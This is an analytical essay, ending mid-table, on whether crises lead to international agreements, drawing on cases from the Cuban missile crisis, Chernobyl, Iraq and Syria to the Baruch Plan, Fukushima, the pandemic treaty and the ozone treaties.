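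Expiry dates made the agreements easier to leave. The umbrella agreement needed renewal in 1999, 2006 and 2013, and each time Russia was better placed to demand changes or refuse. The 2006 renewal reportedly almost failed over liability. New START also ended on a fixed date, so neither government had to take the blame for withdrawing. A permanent agreement would not have removed the disputes, and Russia left the plutonium agreement by passing a law. But it did so nine years after suspending that agreement, whereas an expiring agreement ends as soon as the two sides fail to renew it.

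The most durable benefits of cooperation did not depend on continued goodwill. Cut-up missiles are hard to reassemble, and diluted uranium is hard to turn back into bomb material. Fences and regulations last only if Russia maintains them, but it has its own reasons to do so. American knowledge of the sites was far less durable because it began to go out of date as soon as visits stopped.

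## Crises that were followed by agreement: Cuba, Chernobyl, Iraq and Syria

Governments had years to work out how to cooperate after the Soviet collapse. The four crises below passed much faster, but agreements followed them too. Because all four led to agreements, they can show how a crisis contributes to one, but not how often that happens.

| Shock | Agreement | What existed beforehand | Time from shock to agreement |
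|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline | Clauses in both sides' disarmament drafts | 8 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | US-British draft of August 1962 | 9 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | Advisory guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | 5 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Advisory safety standards | 8 years |
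| Discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol | A little-used power of special inspection | 6 years |
| Sarin attack at Ghouta, August 2013 | US-Russian framework on Syria's chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention | 24 days |

Governments had earlier work to build on in every case, so preparation alone can't explain why some agreements took weeks and others years. How much states had to give up explains more of the difference. The Chernobyl conventions of 1986 required few concessions from any state. Syria had to concede a great deal under its framework, but its government was weak and feared an American attack.

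### The missile crisis and the hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained through diplomatic channels that were far too slow. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how messages arrived late and Kennedy's advisers had to guess what Khrushchev's contradictory letters meant.

Both governments had already proposed a better link. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962, and the Soviet Union added something similar to its own draft in July. But both drafts were for general and complete disarmament, which had little prospect of success, and the Soviet Union would not separate the link from the rest.

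In December 1962, about six weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States suggested that governments could adopt measures to reduce the risk of accidental war one at a time. Moscow accepted a direct communications link with Washington the following spring, and the two sides signed the agreement on 20 June 1963. The crisis had made both governments willing to agree separately on one small item from a stalled disarmament package.

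The agreement did not say when leaders had to use the line, and the Americans had thought it unwise to try to list such situations. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used it to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet's movements, which FAS counts as proof of the line's value. Miller is more guarded. In the same war the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line to threaten independent Soviet action that "may bring us into a clash", and President Jimmy Carter later claimed to have sent one of his toughest messages over it. Although the line can carry threats and lies as easily as reassurance, the two governments kept it running through every later quarrel and agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

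### Why the test ban left out underground tests

Nuclear testing had become a political problem long before the missile crisis. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radioactive fallout, and one of them died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The three governments stopped testing in late 1958 and began talks on a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

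The talks kept failing over underground tests. Distant instruments can detect the debris and sound of an explosion in the open air, but a small underground test registers abroad only as a tremor like that of a small earthquake. American officials therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unidentified tremors. For years they usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of such tremors on Soviet territory, while Soviet negotiators usually offered three.

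These figures imply about 100 doubtful tremors a year. If five of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 68 percent chance of reaching at least one test with 20 visits, and a 14 percent chance with three. Intelligence about where to look would improve both chances.

The American demand also rested partly on a mistake. Air Force analysts had overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had, and their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. With fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests, inspectors would have needed fewer visits.

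Khrushchev's objection to inspection was a clear example of the monitoring trade-off. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In July 1963 the American envoy Averell Harriman assured him that the United States did not want to spy. As Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev compared this assurance to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon in the room alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. He had some grounds for suspicion, since in 1959 President Eisenhower had privately valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

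A test ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and the sea needed no on-site inspections, which made it what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. The United States had proposed versions of it in 1959, 1961 and August 1962, but the Soviet Union refused each time, insisting on a complete ban.

After the crisis, Khrushchev first tried to get that complete ban. In December 1962 he offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans had come down to eight or ten, and Kennedy would have considered five or six, but the two sides never agreed on a number. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer and accepted the limited ban. Harriman and a British envoy, Lord Hailsham, reached Moscow two weeks later, and the negotiators finished the text in ten days, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003). The three governments signed it on 5 August.

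The missile crisis made both leaders more eager to reduce tension, but Khrushchev had other reasons to sign the test ban. The two sides had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and he told Harriman that there was hardly any need for more tests. He was also quarrelling with China, which was preparing its first nuclear test, and Harriman believed he wanted to isolate the Chinese as opponents of a popular treaty. The Soviet Union ended up accepting no inspections, which had also been its position just before the crisis.

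Leaving out underground tests also suited the American military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only after Kennedy promised them an aggressive programme of underground testing, and such tests continued for three decades. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban, because it ended the most visible harm. The treaty did stop atmospheric testing by the three original signatories. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

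Governments finally agreed on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. It has never entered into force, because nine states whose approval it needs haven't ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. President Trump has threatened to resume American tests and has accused Russia and China of testing in secret. Both countries deny the accusation, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

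The American accusations concern explosions of very low yield, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Such tests might go undetected without on-site inspections, which the treaty allows only once it is in force. Governments were already arguing in 1963 about tests they couldn't detect from a distance.

### Chernobyl and the nuclear safety conventions

The explosion at the Chernobyl reactor on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. It admitted the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

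Before Chernobyl, governments had spent more than twenty years discussing what they owed each other in a nuclear accident, according to *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006). Four Nordic countries agreed in 1963 to help each other, but efforts to reach a wider agreement failed later that decade. Watanabe writes in the IAEA's bulletin that the agency circulated model agreements in 1967, and that from 1977 several European states signed agreements with each other on warnings and assistance.

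After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked for work on a binding convention. The IAEA's members settled for advisory guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on sharing information in 1985.

Chatham House writes that Cold War tensions had blocked binding conventions until Chernobyl. Lawyers at the International Atomic Energy Agency say instead that governments saw the benefits of a treaty but expected long negotiations. Once governments cared enough, they completed the negotiations in four months.

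The Soviet position changed most. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had been in power for just over a year, needed to repair the damage from his government's silence, and he called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy. Other governments with nuclear industries wanted to move quickly to restore public confidence in reactors. Negotiators drafted two conventions on the subjects of the two guidelines, and the IAEA's members adopted them on 26 September 1986.

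Notification was easy for states to accept because it revealed so little and required no inspections. A state has to report an accident only if a significant amount of radiation may cross a border, and its neighbours' instruments would probably detect that anyway, as Sweden's did after Chernobyl. States also had a reason to want notification, because any of them might need a warning next time.

The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* requires even less, since each state decides whether it can help and on what terms. Governments also excluded accidents with nuclear weapons from the duty to notify, although a state may report them if it wishes.

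Binding safety standards would have been a much greater burden on governments. States had long accepted binding international safety rules for ships and aircraft, which travel between countries, but each government had treated reactor safety as a national matter because reactors stay in one place. Strict standards would also have forced some countries to close reactors they depended on. Even at Chernobyl, Ukraine kept the last working reactor running until December 2000, more than 14 years after the accident.

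The Convention on Nuclear Safety was adopted only in 1994. By then Western governments had become alarmed about ageing Soviet-designed reactors in Eastern Europe, which outsiders could examine much more easily after 1989. So the end of the Cold War probably contributed to the convention, as did Chernobyl.

It requires each state to have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, to provide enough money and trained staff for safety, and to prepare emergency plans. It sets no detailed technical standards and covers only civilian power plants on land. A state that can't make an old plant safe enough is supposed to close it as soon as practically possible, but may consider its energy needs and economy when choosing the date. That wording let governments with dangerous reactors join without closing them first.

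The notification duty has a similar weakness. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. French and German experts traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government reported one under the convention. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so the duty may not have applied. But the state where an accident happens is the first to judge whether the duty applies, and the convention gives nobody the right to go and check.

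### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors checked its declared nuclear material about twice a year. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the earlier inspectors had visited regularly. Their job was to confirm that declared material was still there, and they had no routine right to look into other buildings.

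Since the early 1970s, the IAEA's standard agreements had allowed "special inspections" if a state's information was inadequate, but the agency had never used one to search an undeclared site. In February 1992 its governing board confirmed that it could do so. A year later the agency asked for a special inspection in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because a special inspection implies that a state has cheated, the agency needed a less accusatory way to visit more places.

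In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Fischer, who worked at the agency for more than two decades, observes that governments tend to give it more power after things go wrong. He writes that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when all was well, but accepted a larger role for it after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and the discoveries in Iraq and North Korea.

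After Iraq, agreement took six years. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency began a review that it hoped to finish in two years. By 1995 it had introduced the measures that existing agreements allowed, such as taking environmental samples at places where inspectors already had access. The remaining measures required new consent from states.

Countries with large civilian nuclear industries, including Germany and Japan, worried about the cost and the risk to their commercial secrets. They also disliked taking on burdens that the nuclear-armed states would escape. The nuclear-armed states promised to accept some of the measures, and in May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a text that each government could then sign with the agency.

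A state with a protocol has to describe much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They can also take samples at other places. A few particles of enriched uranium on a cotton swab can reveal work operators have tried to hide.

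The protocol eases the monitoring trade-off through "managed access". A host state can cover equipment or keep inspectors out of part of a room to protect commercial or military secrets, as long as it gives them another way to answer their question. This works best when the question is narrow, such as whether a building contains enriched uranium.

The protocol stayed voluntary because the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states to accept safeguards but doesn't let the IAEA rewrite agreements they have already signed. Some governments have refused it. Brazil argues that it has accepted enough obligations while the nuclear-armed states keep their weapons. It also has secrets to protect, including the design of its centrifuges and its work on a nuclear-powered submarine.

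About 140 states now have a protocol in force, but several of the most worrying cases have involved states without one in force. Iran signed a protocol in 2003, applied it without ratifying it until 2006, and applied it again from 2016 to 2021 under its nuclear deal with six powers. Syria had no protocol in 2007, when Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. States with nothing to hide find a voluntary agreement easiest to accept. The protocol still helps, because inspectors can spend less effort on those states, and a refusal gives other governments a reason to look more closely.

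Despite the six-year delay, the link between crisis and agreement is unusually clear here, since the protocol addresses the very gap that Iraq exposed.

### Syria and the threat of force

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus where rebels were fighting President Bashar al-Assad. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to the US government's figure of 1,429. President Obama had warned a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". He now prepared to bomb Syria.

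Much of what an agreement would need already existed. The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force since 1997, and its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had years of experience supervising the destruction of stockpiles. Syria was one of the few states that had not joined the convention.

Lugar recalled in his 2016 speech that American officials had also been planning since 2011. They had found that the United States had no good way to destroy large amounts of chemicals in a hostile country. The defence agency that carried out the Nunn-Lugar programme then took less than six months to develop a portable unit for the job.

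On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry said that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week, but that Assad wouldn't do it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea the same day, and Syria welcomed it. Five days later, on 14 September, Kerry and Lavrov agreed on a framework that gave Syria a week to list its stock and until mid-2014 to eliminate it. Syria submitted its accession to the convention that day, and on 27 September the Security Council made the plan binding.

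Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, in the middle of a civil war. No country in the region would accept the most dangerous part, about 600 tonnes. American engineers therefore spent 60 days adapting their equipment for use on a ship, and crews had neutralised the chemicals at sea by August. Facilities in several other countries destroyed the rest.

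Syria did not have to give up its chlorine, which has many civilian uses, though the convention bans using it as a weapon. The framework also punished nobody for the Ghouta attack. If Syria cheated, the Security Council would have to vote again before imposing penalties, and Russia could veto them.

OPCW inspectors soon found traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared, and Syria repeatedly amended its declaration. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, and Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. OPCW investigators also blamed Syrian forces for several chlorine attacks, including one that killed 43 people at Douma in April 2018. Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might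 need checking, compared with the 23 that Assad's government had originally declared.

The argument that the threat of force worked is based on timing. Assad's government had never joined the convention, then did so within weeks of an attack becoming likely. Kerry's remark also gave Assad a way to avoid the attack, and a government has little reason to comply with a threat if it will be attacked anyway.

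The American threat to attack Syria was weakening by the time Assad agreed to give up his chemical weapons. The British parliament had voted against joining an attack, and Obama had asked for approval from a Congress that seemed likely to refuse. Russia wanted a deal because it would prevent an American attack on its ally and keep the weapons away from jihadists. Assad also conceded less than it appeared. He kept his conventional forces and some chemical capability, and other governments now needed his cooperation to carry out the plan. The threat probably explains why Syria agreed in September 2013, but without Russia it might well have led to bombing instead of a deal.

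A threat can fade, like the fear that follows a crisis. Once an American attack seemed unlikely, Assad had less reason to keep his promises. The United States struck a Syrian air base after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, but the chemical attack on Douma came a year later. Even so, removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals was a large gain, because Assad could no longer use them and rebels could no longer capture them.

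Coercion of this kind works only against a state that can't retaliate with much force. Iraq, too, accepted inspectors in 1991 after losing a war. The United States could not have forced the Soviet Union to accept inspections in 1963, and trying would have confirmed Khrushchev's fears about what the inspectors were for. Washington and Moscow both wanted Syria's chemical weapons gone, and they cooperated without having to admit inspectors or give up weapons or secrets of their own.

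## Crises without agreement and agreements without a crisis

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 was a greater shock than any of these four crises. Ten months later the United States offered to dispose of its atomic bombs under international control, but no agreement followed. Several later crises also led to little or no cooperation, and governments made some of their most effective agreements when no disaster had prompted them.

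### The Baruch Plan after Hiroshima

The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to find ways to keep atomic energy peaceful. The American proposal came from a panel headed by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, with Robert Oppenheimer as its physicist. The panel doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear plants, so it proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Any such plant in national hands would then be a clear sign of cheating, and inspectors would not have to guess its purpose.

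President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch added a provision for swift punishment of violators, which none of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said on 14 June 1946, in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

The two sides disagreed most fundamentally about the order of events. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. But the authority would survey the world's uranium early on, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal secrets first. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could withdraw after the survey having given up very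 little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and would have to show both under the plan.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then consider how to check compliance, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

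Invented numbers can illustrate why each side rejected the other's sequence. Suppose a completed deal is worth 5 to each side, and the Soviet Union loses 4 if the Americans stop after the survey. The Soviet Union should then accept Baruch's plan only if it sees at least a 44 percent chance that the Americans will finish, since 5 × 0.44 is about equal to 4 × 0.56. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would give up its bombs and might never get inspections. If it loses 20 in that case, it should accept only if it sees at least an 80 percent chance that the Soviet Union will allow them. If each government sees only a 30 percent chance that the other will keep its word, each will reject the other's plan, even though both would gain from a completed deal.

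Smaller steps can reduce this problem, as they did when Russia sold its weapons uranium in instalments. They would have helped less in 1946, because a few hidden bombs could have been decisive and the Soviet Union could not have made the location of a uranium mine secret again after revealing it.

Inspection was just as hard to agree on. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their state's existence. In October 1946, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

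Soviet policy seemed to soften that autumn. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses cables from Stalin's files to show that his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding international inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and that Stalin approved two days later. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the country looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. But the new bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. The cables show that Soviet officials paid careful attention to how their position looked, but not that Stalin wanted a deal.

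Most of the public attention went to the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Wallace and other critics pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had stressed the veto so much that he left himself little room to compromise.

The UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council then left the vote without effect.

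Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

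Hiroshima changed what governments were willing to propose. Nobody in the 1940s suggested that an international body should own the factories for any other weapon. But only the United States had the bomb, so the shock showed American leaders what they would be giving up and Soviet leaders what they lacked. The two governments had no sequence of steps that neither would regret if the other stopped halfway.

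### Reactor safety after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima, and more than 160,000 people fled nearby towns, according to The Japan Times (2015). Unlike in 1946, governments already had a treaty to build on, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and they used it to improve their national reports and reviews of each other's plants.

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed to go further, with an amendment on how states design and build nuclear plants, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). New plants would have to prevent accidents and, if one happened, avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding area. Owners of older plants would also have to make improvements towards the same goal. The following April, two thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal.

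The United States and Russia opposed the amendment together, months after Russia seized Crimea. According to Swissinfo, the United States generated more nuclear power than any other country, and Russia exported the most reactors. Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015) reports that Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, said many countries feared the cost of refitting old plants and some would have struggled to get a changed treaty through their parliaments. American critics of the amendment replied that their industry had spent billions of dollars on safety since Fukushima.

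The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. Its president, the Argentine ambassador Rafael Grossi, offered a declaration instead when it became clear that the parties would not agree on the amendment, according to the IAEA. All 77 parties accepted it. The Vienna Declaration contains principles from the Swiss proposal, but they are not legally binding. States have to report on how they put them into practice, according to Germany's environment ministry.

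States adopted the Swiss principles but not a legal duty to follow them. Wanner called this a success for nuclear safety worldwide in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a press release from his own agency, ENSI. But Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved".

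Opponents of an amendment had a reasonable argument. Ratification could have taken many years, as it did for the 2005 amendment on protecting nuclear material, while a declaration applied at once. But a government can ignore a declaration more easily, and the countries with the most to pay were the ones that preferred it.

The states that would have had to pay for the amendment did not consent to it. Secrecy wasn't the obstacle, because the convention covers civilian plants and parties already reviewed each other's reports. The Chernobyl conventions of 1986, by contrast, cost governments very little. Fukushima also did most of its damage inside Japan, so other governments could treat it as a reason to check their own reactors rather than accept new obligations.

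### COVID-19 and the missing annex

COVID-19 killed millions of people and did harm in almost every country. Governments set up a body to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021. It held 13 formal rounds of talks and finished a text in April 2025, according to IISD. The World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries had voted for it, none had voted against and 11 had abstained, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The United States refused to take part and left the WHO in January 2026.

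The negotiators had put off the hardest question, which was how to share virus samples and the products made from them. Companies need samples of a new virus, or at least its genetic sequence, to develop tests and vaccines. Countries where outbreaks begin want a guaranteed share of those tests and vaccines in return for providing the samples or sequences. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because companies were using them to develop vaccines it couldn't afford. Governments agreed on a sharing system in 2011, but only for influenza.

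The Pandemic Agreement leaves the rules for other diseases to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. According to PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, states can't sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly has adopted this annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

The Assembly was supposed to consider the annex in May 2026 but extended the talks by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. African countries want the countries that provide samples and raw data to keep control of them, and want users to accept binding obligations early on. The European Union wants to link existing laboratories and databases through common rules and allow several ways to get access. Both proposals include a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO and legally binding contracts.

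The disagreement is largely about when a company's obligations begin. In December 2025, more than 80 states submitted draft contracts that would tie access to benefits from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that imposing full obligations at the earliest stage would slow research, burden small companies and encourage users to get the data elsewhere.

That last possibility weakens the position of countries that provide samples, because a virus sequence is easy to copy and a company may not need the official system. Pakistan answered at the November talks that finding data somewhere isn't the same as having lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share quickly when they "can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

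The urgency had largely gone by then. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that after the September round, some delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. In November the WHO's director-general urged negotiators to accept a system that works and improve it later. The talks ended on 13 November without a finished text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Almost seven years after the outbreak began, no state has been able to sign the agreement.

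In 2024 governments agreed on a smaller reform, amending the International Health Regulations, which already bound nearly every state. The amendments took effect in September 2025. This supports the idea that governments can act faster through existing institutions. The new pandemic treaty lacked an agreement on what each country would receive. The pandemic hurt every country, but rich countries got vaccines first, so governments wanted different things afterward.

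### Biological weapons with and without an attack

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not follow a biological attack or accident. Britain had proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and presented a draft treaty the next year. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. Developing them could also show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

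The death of about 6,000 sheep near an army test site in Utah in March 1968, after a trial of nerve gas, may have contributed to Nixon's decision. Although nerve gas is a chemical weapon, the deaths drew attention in Congress to the biological weapons programme as well as the chemical one. But the incident was far less serious than the Cuban missile crisis, and Nixon had strategic reasons for his decision.

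The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together. It dropped this condition in March 1971, and states began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block an investigation.

The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons, so it could accept a ban without inspections. Paul Scharre, in a book excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, argues that countries keep to bans mainly because they fear retaliation in kind, and that simple, complete bans tend to do better than complicated rules. The 1972 ban was simple and complete, but the United States had given up the means to retaliate in kind, and other countries have no reason to retaliate against a programme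 that stays secret, as the Soviet one was meant to.

In 1995 governments began negotiating a verification protocol to add the missing checks. By spring 2001 they had a text of about 200 pages that provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the United States announced that it would not support the text, even with changes. American officials said the protocol would expose biodefence work and company secrets without catching cheats. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that states disagreed about export controls.

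Then, starting in September, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Kingdon's theory would predict a policy window, because the public was frightened, a detailed draft existed, and the treaty's members were due to meet in Geneva that November. But on the last day of the meeting, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group that had negotiated the protocol. The other members objected, and the conference adjourned for a year.

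The American objections still applied after the attack. Inspectors would have seen company secrets, and biodefence research had become more valuable and more sensitive. The crisis therefore increased both the fear of having no agreement and what the United States stood to lose from inspections.

The protocol also didn't seem to address the danger the letters had exposed. It was meant to check whether states were making weapons, while the attack looked like the work of an individual. Investigators soon found that the anthrax belonged to a strain used in American laboratories. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the army's biodefence institute, who killed himself in 2008 before any trial. However, an outside scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. Visits to biodefence laboratories might have encouraged better security but could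 hardly have stopped a trusted employee.

The United States responded to the attacks with national measures. Congress tightened the rules on who could handle dangerous pathogens, and spending on biodefence rose steeply. A draft protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention was ready in 2001, but the US government did not believe it would help. The convention still has no standing verification system.

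### How the ozone treaties began

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer. For the next decade the prediction rested on theory, with no visible damage.

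Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985. In May, British scientists reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen sharply. The news of the ozone hole therefore can't have caused the convention.

In the Vienna Convention, states agreed to cooperate on research and exchange information, but they set no limits on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, which most of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its own factories could easily meet. Each side proposed a rule that would mainly burden the other. The two sides agreed to keep negotiating.

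The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 went much further. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. The ozone hole had made news around the world in the meantime, but scientists had not yet established what caused it, and Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later played down its influence on the talks. DuPont, the largest producer, had also come out in favour of international limits in 1986, and American companies preferred a treaty to strict rules that applied only to them.

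The ozone hole's effect on the next agreement is clearer. Evidence from research flights over Antarctica, published just after the Montreal meeting, tied the damage to chlorine from CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the gases completely and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes.

CFCs were also unusually easy to control. A few companies made most of them, and factories can report production without revealing military secrets. Members of the protocol may not buy the gases from countries outside it, so countries that stay out lose those sales. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the air, without entering a factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Measurements pointed to eastern China as a major source, and emissions soon fell sharply.

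Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the Montreal Protocol in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with a similar plan. In 2013 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to work together on the issue. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. It requires countries to cut HFCs by at least 80 percent over about three decades.

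No disaster involving HFCs had happened. The negotiators had an existing treaty, a fund and available substitutes, and they gave poorer countries later deadlines. India, some of its neighbours and several Gulf states got the latest deadlines. The Pandemic Agreement's negotiators have not yet found a similar way to divide the burden.

### Does foresight ever produce lasting rules?

Wilkinson and colleagues write that durable governance regimes "rarely emerge through foresight alone". The Vienna Convention is a counterexample, since governments adopted it in 1985 in response to a prediction and it is still in force 41 years later. But they committed to very little at the time, and the ozone hole later helped them agree to do more.

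The Kigali Amendment is a stronger counterexample because it requires deep cuts. But it amended a treaty that the ozone hole had helped to strengthen, so an earlier crisis may have contributed. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted more than fifty years as a legal text, but it didn't restrain the Soviet Union.

The word "alone" makes the claim hard to disprove, because almost every agreement has some alarming event in its past, such as the sheep deaths in Utah, and almost every response to a crisis uses work by people who saw the danger coming. A more useful claim is that governments seldom accept burdensome limits for the first time because of a prediction. Once an institution exists and has worked, they may strengthen it without another shock.

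Agreements that follow crises aren't necessarily more durable. The original Nunn-Lugar agreement with Russia, for example, ended after 21 years. A crisis and a prepared draft don't guarantee an agreement either. Negotiators had a detailed text in 1946, in 2001 and after Fukushima, but states didn't adopt any of the three.

### The cases compared

The table lists the main historical cases and counts the programmes that grew out of the Soviet collapse as one case. "Depth" again means how much states had to reveal or give up. The ratings are judgements, and several could reasonably be different.

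| Case | Crisis beforehand | Harm or danger | Draft ready | Monitoring feasible | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | No | Shared | Yes | Yes | High |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | One-sided | Yes | No | No agreement |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Shared | Yes | Not needed | Low |
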